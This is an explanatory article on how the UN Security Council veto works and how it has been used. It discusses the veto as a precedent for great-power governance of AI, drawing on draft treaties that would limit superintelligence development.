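# The UN Security Council veto as a precedent for great-power governance of AI

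## How the Security Council veto works and how it has been used

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its decisions bind every UN member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats and are known as the permanent five, or P5. Since 1945 each of them has had a veto, the power to defeat a substantive proposal by voting against it, however many members vote in favour. This arrangement interests people planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Many of them expect states to negotiate some agreement over AGI, and the UN's founding is a prominent modern case of great powers designing an institution for the whole world. Some see the Council as a model for a limited directorate, a small group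 of great powers that jointly set and enforce rules for others. Others see it as a warning about lock-in, in which the states that gain from an early distribution of power can block any later change to it. Designers of a possible international AGI project borrow from it when deciding who may block which decisions. Sceptics of UN-led enforcement argue that the veto would stall it.

### The voting rule

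Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. A procedural decision, such as adopting an agenda, passes with any nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A substantive draft can therefore fail because it gets fewer than nine votes or because a permanent member vetoes it, and both happened on 30 October 2026.

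In 2026, the Security Council voted on the same day on two rival drafts about Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975 and whose independence movement, the Polisario Front, wants a vote on self-determination. The US draft supported Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). Russia's draft, which would have extended the mission for another year, received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. It was six votes short of the nine required, so the United States did not need its veto, as Lederer reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

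In practice, the Council treats only a vote against as a veto, so a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although the phrase "concurring votes" might suggest that all five must vote yes. Gaston recounts in *Beyond the Veto* (2026) that Russia had abstained a year earlier, when the Council renewed the same mission in a resolution that already took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks. That resolution passed. A permanent member that dislikes a text can thus let it pass without endorsing it.

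The procedural exception makes it hard for a single permanent member to keep a subject off the agenda. In September 2026, Russia objected to the agenda item under which the Council was considering sanctions monitoring on Iran. The Council went ahead to a vote, and Russia and China had to veto the draft itself, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

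Article 27 also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, but members have largely stopped observing this rule. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, under which the Council can order binding sanctions or force, so a permanent member can follow it and still veto coercive measures against itself. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. The study cites a scholar who found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina invoked the rule in 1960 and did not take part in a vote on the removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory to Israel.

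Russia did not abstain in February 2022, when it vetoed a draft deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, and Norway told the Council that it should have. States can evade the duty to abstain because they disagree about what makes a country a "party to a dispute" and because many resolutions do not identify the chapter they fall under. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define the term, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). None of the other permanent members raised the duty when Russia vetoed a draft on its Crimea referendum in 2014. Security Council Report suggests that they may not have wanted anyone to question their own votes later.

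### The bargain of 1945

The Charter's drafters wrote it with the failure of the League of Nations in mind. The League's Council required unanimity, so any member could block action. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and in the 1930s the League failed to deal with Japan's invasion of Manchuria and Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. Giving a veto only to the great powers reduced the number of states that could block action, and the major powers defended it at the time as an improvement on unanimity.

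By December 1943, American planners had drafted a plan for a small executive council on security matters, with a veto for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. The four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944 and agreed on what was in effect the first draft of the UN Charter, including the Security Council's composition and powers. The voting rule took its lasting form at Yalta in February 1945, where Stalin committed the Soviet Union to joining the UN and demanded a great-power veto. Under the Yalta formula, permanent members could veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones.

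Smaller states opposed the formula when the full conference opened in San Francisco that April. Some argued that it violated the sovereign equality of states, and some warned that naming permanent members in the Charter would stop the organisation from adapting as power shifted. They particularly objected to extending the veto to peaceful settlement, which would not require anyone to send troops. Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

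The four sponsoring governments gave a more formal reason in a joint statement that France later supported. They argued that permanent members could not be expected to take on the duty of acting to keep the peace "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". This argument applies most strongly to enforcement, because their armies would do the fighting. It is a weaker defence of the veto over peaceful settlement, which the sponsors also obtained.

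Van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote *Research note on the UN Charter* for Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They judge that the veto itself was close to inevitable. The US Congress insisted on an American veto, which meant that at least the Soviet Union had to have one too. The founders also expected the UN to command a serious military force, which was one of the main reasons for a veto. The veto remained even though that force was never created and the committee meant to direct it was effectively defunct by 1948.

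Other features look more accidental to Van der Merwe and Hadshar. France owes its seat largely to Churchill, who apparently wanted a second European power to balance American influence in the Western bloc, and the French had to be persuaded to accept. The veto may also not have needed to be so broad. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that within a couple of years both superpowers were using it on matters other than war and peace, and that this set a lasting habit of obstruction. The voting record fits that claim only for the Soviet Union, since the United States cast no veto before 1970. They spent 20 hours on their note, and no specialists reviewed it. However, Security Council Report agrees with their central point that the great powers would not have joined without the veto.

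### The record since 1946

The figures below come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a running tally kept by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure. This version is dated 7 April 2026, and the 1946–1989 column was obtained by subtraction.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On UN membership | On peace and security | 1946–1989 | From 1990 |
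|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 51 | 105 | 114 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 87 | 67 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 260 | 232 | 88 |

Security Council Report also counts 320 vetoes, but only to the end of 2025, so the match is a coincidence. Its total includes two vetoes cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged casting them, but Sievers and Daws leave them out because no official record shows who cast them. Without them, the count at the end of 2025 was 318. Russia and China both vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April 2026, which brought the public total to 320.

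Counts also differ because some are of vetoes cast and others are of proposals blocked. Two or three permanent members can veto the same draft, so the 320 vetoes in the table blocked only 265 proposals, including amendments. Security Council Report counts 96 Soviet vetoes during the Cold War, 37 of them on membership, although it draws on Sievers and Daws's data, where the numbers are 114 and 51. The table's figures are safer because they add up to its totals.

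At least two more vetoed drafts have followed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel on Iran sanctions, with 11 votes in favour and 2 against (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara six weeks later. These bring the public total to at least 323.

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft about foreign troops in Lebanon and Syria. Many of its early vetoes concerned UN membership. Moscow believed that Western states were unfairly keeping out the socialist countries of Eastern Europe, and it retaliated by vetoing applicants such as Italy, Japan, Ireland and Austria, some of them several times as they reapplied. Sievers and Daws argue in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025) that these membership vetoes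 make the raw totals misleading. In the April 2026 figures, Russia has cast 62 more vetoes than the United States overall, but only 18 more on questions of peace and security.

The lack of early American vetoes also needs to be read in light of the UN's membership. In its first two decades, the General Assembly leaned towards the West and the United States cast no vetoes. The pattern reversed after decolonisation changed the membership. A permanent member with enough support can defeat a text by denying it the required majority, as happened to Russia's Western Sahara draft, so a veto count measures how often a state was outvoted as well as how often it obstructed.

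The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and has used the power more than any other permanent member since, most often to stop decisions it considered harmful to Israel. The United States, Britain and France also jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, and Britain vetoed seven on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The Council still imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and 1968 and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, its only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War.

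Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade, when the United States was predominant and the permanent members got on comparatively well. France and Britain have not cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in preventing condemnation of its invasion of Panama. Vetoes by the other three permanent members blocked 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the decade from 2015 to 2024, roughly tripling the annual rate. The seven drafts blocked in 2024 were the most since 1986.

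Three conflicts account for about seven in ten of the drafts blocked since 2000. On Syria, whose civil war began in 2011 and had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015, Russia vetoed 18 drafts, and China joined it on ten of them. On the Middle East including the Palestinian question, the category that covers Gaza, the United States vetoed 17 drafts, including two on the Gaza war in 2025 alone, and Russia and China vetoed two others. On Ukraine, Russia vetoed four drafts, including one that would have set up a tribunal for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. In February 2025 it also vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution calling for a swift end to the war. One amendment would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the resolution passed without either.

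China's use of the veto has changed too. It cast 15 vetoes from 2007 to the end of 2025, all of them together with Russia. It still vetoes less often than Russia, and often abstains when Russia vetoes alone.

### Ways around a veto

Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, so states that object to the veto have turned to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. The oldest way around the veto is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the Assembly adopted in November 1950 to break the Council's deadlock over the Korean War. It allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting to keep the peace. These measures can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

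Either body can start the process. The Council can refer a crisis to the Assembly with nine votes, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it is procedural. The Council has done this eight times, most recently in February 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Assembly can also convene an emergency special session by majority vote, and has invoked the procedure itself five times. Recommendations from such a session need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

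Under this procedure the Assembly can only make recommendations, so it cannot order sanctions or oblige any state to send troops. It has used the procedure to recommend force once, for Korea in February 1951, and scholars still disagree about whether that resolution did more than endorse what the Security Council had already authorised. Results depend on whether states are willing to act. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of war damage in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up. In December 2024 it demanded an immediate and permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but the war was still going on the following September, when the Assembly endorsed a declaration calling for it to end.

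The Assembly no longer strictly needs Uniting for Peace, because it now meets throughout the year and in practice takes up crises while the Council is still considering them. In 2016 it created a body, without using the procedure, to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria for future prosecutions. A permanent member can therefore block enforcement but cannot stop other states from investigating.

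A newer procedure relies on publicity. Under resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022 on Liechtenstein's initiative, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the subject. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It need not explain itself, but through 2025 every permanent member concerned chose to speak. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the resolution and gave up little by doing so. France and Britain had not vetoed anything for more than thirty years, and many American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, a subject the Assembly already debated regularly.

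There is little sign that the debates restrain the permanent members. They vetoed 17 drafts and three amendments between the resolution's adoption and September 2025, a faster pace than the average for the preceding years. Nothing in the record suggests that they would have cast more vetoes without the debates, though they might have. A debate does not override a veto, and the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded at the session on the Iran vote that it "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). After the Western Sahara veto, the Assembly debated for two days in November 2026 while the peacekeeping mission went into liquidation. Gaston argues that the Assembly could preserve such a mission's monitoring and liaison work under its own authority.

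### Vetoes threatened but never cast

Veto tallies omit drafts that were abandoned or changed before a vote because of a veto threat. Diplomats call such a threat a pocket or hidden veto. Evidence is scarce because a draft usually becomes an official document only when its sponsors expect it to pass, and a threat may be only a hint in a private conversation. In one well-known case, NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without seeking the Council's authorisation because its members feared a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto. Security Council Report also lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where threatened vetoes prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

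The Hormuz draft of April 2026 was weakened before the vote and then vetoed. Iran had effectively blockaded the strait, and the Gulf states wanted the Council to authorise force to protect shipping. The sponsors dropped that authorisation before the vote, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Lederer and Amiri's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (2026) reports that the draft was repeatedly weakened in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both vetoed it anyway, with 11 members voting in favour and two abstaining. The tally records the two vetoes but not the sponsors' earlier concession on the use of force.

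Some recorded vetoes, on the other hand, blocked less than they appear to have. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) explains that sponsors sometimes put a draft to the vote knowing it will fail, to show support for a cause or to get each member's position on record. Russia went further in 2022, telling the Assembly that vetoes rarely reflect disagreements of principle and often follow from tactical struggles meant to make an opponent look bad. It also maintains that the veto pushes members towards compromise. That claim is self-serving, but it has some support. Russia had vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid to Syria that same month, and the Council then reached an agreement that kept the aid going.

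## The case for giving the leading AI powers a veto

The United States and the Soviet Union made the veto a condition of joining the UN in 1945. People who want great powers to govern AI jointly can argue from this precedent. A state strong enough to wreck an agreement by staying outside it will join only if the other members cannot turn the agreement against it, and a veto gives it that assurance. Supporters of shared control also worry that a body able to stop everyone in the world from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at virtually all intellectual tasks, would be dangerous if one government controlled it. If the members can block each other, none of them can use the body to rule the rest.

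The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the most extreme form of such power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain. Under this definition, several states could run the agency together as a collective singleton.

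Kokotajlo (2025) compares international coordination over AGI to the Security Council in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and was sharing a reply to it by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the discussion, a reader asked what could replace an AI hegemon if attack beats defence. Kokotajlo, who thinks attack generally does win where AI is concerned, answered that international coordination would be "one hegemon" only in about the sense that the Security Council is, and so "not in the really dangerous sense".

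The comparison is reassuring partly because the Council is weak. It has no army, and its permanent members can act without it, as three of them did in Kosovo. It has neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition. A body that reliably kept every state and company from building superintelligence would come much closer to having both, so the world would depend far more on its members' ability to restrain each other.

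### Whether the 1945 veto was avoidable

James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. James still mostly agrees with van der Merwe and Hadshar, who find that a veto was close to inevitable. James concludes that three was "the irreducible number" of vetoes, because there would have been no UN without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

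The other seats were less settled. France signalled before the San Francisco conference that it would not take a permanent seat, but changed its mind partly because a veto could keep the Council out of its colonial affairs. Roosevelt wanted the powers to consider Brazil as a sixth permanent member, and Stalin would have preferred only two.

The scope of the veto was also unsettled until the last weeks. The American plan of December 1943 left open whether decisions on disputes and force would need all four permanent members to agree or only a three-fourths vote. On 1 June 1945 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a veto even over what the Council could discuss. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised this with Stalin in Moscow five days later. The demand had looked like a condition of Soviet membership, but Stalin dropped it, calling it an insignificant matter. Edward Stettinius,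 the US Secretary of State, believed the conference would have failed to create the UN if Stalin had held firm.

The great powers disagreed most over whether a permanent member should have to abstain from voting on a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans, British and Chinese at first wanted that rule for all disputes. The Soviet Union, which could expect few friends on the Council, refused. American leaders then began to see the appeal of the Soviet position. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. The compromise at Yalta required parties to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement.

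This history supports the argument about participation most strongly for states that expect to be outvoted. China would have similar reasons to be cautious about an AI institution in which the United States and its allies held most of the votes. The American case for a veto rested on domestic politics. Truman later wrote that the Senate, which approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

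The case for a veto as broad as the one the founders adopted is much weaker. Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, shared the smaller states' objection to a veto over peaceful settlement. He suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, or passing a vetoed matter to a regional body. The permanent members took up neither idea, so nobody found out whether they would have accepted a narrower veto.

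### The attempt to remove the veto in 1946

A year later the United States proposed to do without the veto for one technology, atomic energy. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading technical adviser, completed a plan for international control. The committee did not believe that inspections alone would work, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all uranium mining and refining and every other activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain too much if the system broke down.

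Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN, and Baruch rewrote it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the new version as more hawkish and more favourable to business. It would have left more of the mining and refining to private companies and begun with a survey of Soviet resources. It promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. It would also have abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Summerscales (2026) considers this the most important change.

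Under Baruch's terms, the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it could therefore have learned about Soviet resources and then withdrawn with little loss, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". The terms would have removed the Soviet Union's formal veto while leaving the United States with a practical one.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet answer on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. His plan reversed Baruch's order by having states destroy all atomic weapons first, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set penalties under its own laws, and the veto would still apply. Soviet officials saw the Security Council as American-dominated and expected the same of any new authority. D.V. Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising their delegation, thought such an authority would probably be American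 in practice. Inspections could also have shown the United States where to strike. According to *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005), Stalin was unwilling to accept a plan that might have locked in the American nuclear advantage even briefly.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, a separate body from the Security Council, approved the plan at the end of December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Nobody vetoed the plan in the commission, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar record the vote as a Soviet veto, and Zaidi and Dafoe in one passage place it in the Security Council. But the commission reported to the Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, so Baruch needed Soviet consent to a plan that would take that veto away. Williams writes that the Soviet Union opposed the plan in the Council, and observers therefore understood the abstentions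 as a veto in effect.

Summerscales offers some evidence that the veto clause killed the plan, and reports that Moscow was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version but rejected Baruch's immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail without it. Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb from August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to surrender it. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

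A plan that kept the veto would therefore probably have failed too. In this episode, a great power refused to join an institution that could act against it over its objection, but that does not show it would have joined if it had kept its veto.

Some Americans thought at the time that Baruch was contesting the wrong clause. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that a veto would hardly matter if the control system broke down, because cooperation in the UN would collapse too. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that once one state had violated the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war. If they were right, Baruch could have conceded the veto without losing much, and so could a negotiator on AI. By the same reasoning, a veto is worth less to the state that holds it, because it cannot stop rivals from acting outside the institution.

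### An AI council with two members

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) apply the idea in a full draft treaty. MIRI considers developing superintelligence under present conditions an extinction risk. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

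Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement cannot work without both leading powers. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They therefore put an Executive Council at the top, with only the United States and China as its initial members. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, verify how their owners use them and propose changes to the technical limits. The Council would need consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

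AI may change faster than two governments can negotiate, so the draft includes an emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either member could block approval. The draft leaves unclear whether a member could veto the change before the thirty days ended, and whether the head could issue it again afterwards.

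The United States and China could each also block individual projects. Before a run between the two limits began, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse approval or demand changes.

### What a veto protects

A veto has the same result as a failure to agree. In the Security Council, that usually means no action is taken, so a veto protects a government from sanctions or intervention. It can also end an operation that needs regular renewal, such as the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara.

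Under the MIRI draft, large training runs would already be illegal, and either the United States or China could block the other's proposal to raise the limit. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the rules harder to loosen under short-term pressure. The table compares the effect of one power's refusal in different cases.

| Decision | Result if one power refuses |
|---|---|
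| Security Council: impose sanctions or authorise force | No action |
| Security Council: renew a peacekeeping mission | The mission ends |
| MIRI draft: raise the limit on training | The stricter limit stays |
| MIRI draft: approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start |
| MIRI draft: keep an emergency tightening beyond thirty days | The looser limit returns |
| MIRI draft: order an inspection of a suspected site | No inspection |

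The last two rows show where a veto could again block a needed change. A fixed limit on computing becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The draft would ban research into better training methods, but if that ban failed completely, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years match one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than went into DeepSeek-R1. The limit would then have to be lowered. The draft provides for review conferences every three years, but either power could block the change because any amendment would need both powers' consent.

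Before Yalta, the great powers disagreed over whether a member could veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. Inspections raise the same question. The Executive Council would need consensus to approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) or to find that a state had broken the agreement. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so China or the United States could block a challenge inspection of its own data centres.

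Some checks would continue without a vote. Declared facilities would be monitored continuously, the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments, and each government would keep using its own intelligence services. If these uncovered a violation, any party could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. The Council would review such an action but would not have to authorise it first. Wallace's point of 1946 thus becomes part of the treaty, and a veto would not shield a violator from the other states. But the final safeguard against cheating by one nuclear power would be an attack by another, and the attacker could presumably veto any Council condemnation.

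A violator would face more pressure if new AI chips stopped working by default unless several parties kept approving them. Scher and colleagues mention such a licensing system but leave it out of their draft. Under it, a government that refused an inspection could lose the use of its chips without anyone having to win a vote or launch a strike. But the system would also let each power shut down much of the other's AI industry over an unrelated dispute, so both might reject it.

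### Which states would hold a veto, and what the others would get

The permanent five are not the five leading AI powers, which is a good reason not to copy the Council's list of veto holders, and the MIRI draft does not copy it. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members, like other states with substantial economic and military resources, to join only if it serves their interests. They leave any seats beyond the first two to negotiation.

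The argument about participation suggests giving a seat to any state that could ruin the agreement by refusing to join. The United States and China clearly qualify. It is less clear whether any other state does. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years before another developer caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide. They believe the two could persuade most countries to join, and could use sanctions or stronger measures against the rest. Their view assumes no third country is strong enough to hold out for a veto of its own. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its political status makes a seat unlikely. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

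Adding members would bring in more of the states that could cause trouble, but it would also give more states the power to block a necessary change. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council for that reason. The UN's founders were less selective. They gave seats to France and China, although neither was a leading power in 1945. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia.

A harder objection is that a directorate protects its own members better than it protects other states. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together order an inspection in Brazil or India, while each could block one on its own territory. Their inspectors would decide whether other countries' medium-sized training runs could go ahead. The two could amend the treaty for all parties, while the others could only make recommendations. A state that withdrew would have to hand over or disable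 its large chip clusters.

The Security Council gives its elected members more influence than the Executive Council would give other states. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members to pass a resolution. The Executive Council would have no elected members, although it could invite other states to join its discussions as non-voting participants.

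Smaller states might still accept these terms. They would share the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and they could keep using AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present race carries a greater risk of it. If that is correct, a country without a veto could reasonably prefer the directorate to the race. It would still have little protection from the two powers when they agreed, because neither would use its veto.

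## The case that Security Council enforcement of AI rules would stall

When the great powers disagree, the Security Council may be unable to act. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese. If either government broke an agreement on AI, or protected a company that had, it could veto the Council's response. It could also veto action against a friendly state that sheltered developers from the rules.

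Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a UN-led project with one run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It rates the coalition as more feasible and less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and would be more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict. The note mentions stalemate in a single line and does not specify which decisions would go to the Council, although the risk depends heavily on the decision.

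### Where a treaty would meet the veto

States do not need a Council vote to make a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France and China, which could not block it and did not join until 1992.

The veto matters when a state is accused of breaking the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reports violations to the Security Council because it has few penalties of its own. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a violation can complain to the Council, which may then investigate. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. Russia had little evidence, so the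 failure to investigate probably did no harm. But the United States could have vetoed the inquiry even if the evidence had been good, and an AI treaty with the same clause would let the United States and China block inquiries into their own developers.

Treaty members can also punish a violator themselves. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, although Russia had long shielded Syria in the Council. Losing voting rights is a mild penalty, but an AI agreement could withhold something more valuable. Under Forethought's coalition plan, countries that kept training frontier models outside the project would lose access to AI-related trade. The coalition could do this without a Council vote, though the threat would work best against countries that depend on it for chips or models, and less well against China.

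### A law for every state

The Council can also make rules itself. In April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution forbids states from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to secure dangerous materials, control their export and outlaw attempts by these groups to get such weapons. These duties bind states that never joined the weapons treaties, and no national parliament had to ratify them. Some governments objected that fifteen states were legislating for the rest.

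Enforcement is weak. A committee of the Council's members collects reports from governments and matches states that need help with those that offer it. It does not prosecute violations, and it works by consensus, so any member can hold it up. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but a report may list laws that nobody applies. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032 and still discusses its work. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that at a briefing in March 2026, China's ambassador called for global cooperation against proliferation and for attention to every country's legitimate security concerns.

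A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large training runs or make developers report serious incidents. States must already outlaw assistance to non-state groups seeking biological weapons, and that duty arguably covers assistance given through an AI model.

However, the permanent members could easily accept Resolution 1540 because it targeted terrorists and smugglers and left the members' own arsenals alone. A licensing rule for AI would constrain companies that the United States and China regard as sources of economic and military strength. Resolution 1540 is therefore a better precedent for a ban on helping terrorists than for a limit on frontier AI development.

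### North Korea and Iran

The Council's sanctions on North Korea and Iran are a harder test, because both states had ties to permanent members. The five permanent members still voted together on these sanctions for about a decade.

| Date | Draft | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Impose first nuclear sanctions on North Korea | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
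| June 2010 | Tighten sanctions on Iran | 12 | 2 | 1 | Adopted |
| July 2015 | Endorse the Iran nuclear deal | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| December 2017 | Cut North Korea's fuel imports | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| May 2022 | Cut North Korea's fuel imports further | 13 | 2 | 0 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| March 2024 | Renew the expert panel on North Korea | 13 | 1 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| September 2025 | Keep sanctions on Iran lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Too few votes |
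| September 2026 | Extend the expert panel on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only five days after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. It added more after later tests, usually once American and Chinese diplomats had agreed on the text. By the end of 2017 the sanctions banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. The five permanent members' agreement made the programme more expensive, but North Korea carried out five more tests after the first and kept its weapons.

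The December 2017 resolution also committed the Council to further fuel cuts if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022. Two months later the United States proposed lowering the fuel cap to 375,000 barrels, and China and Russia vetoed the draft. They argued that more sanctions would hurt civilians and that Washington should have answered North Korea's earlier pause in testing with concessions. They could block the cuts despite the 2017 commitment because the cuts required a new vote.

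Russia's veto in March 2024 ended the panel of experts that had documented violations of UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The panel was by then looking into Russia's own conduct, following reports that it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The sanctions remain legally in force because repealing them would require another resolution, which the United States could veto.

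The Iran deal of 2015 included a device meant to get around this problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions on condition that they could "snap back". Snapback worked as follows:

1. A state in the deal notified the Council that it believed another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
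3. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.
4. If no resolution had passed after thirty days, the old sanctions applied again.

Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto. They had accepted this in 2015, when they wanted the deal and did not know whether anyone would use the procedure.

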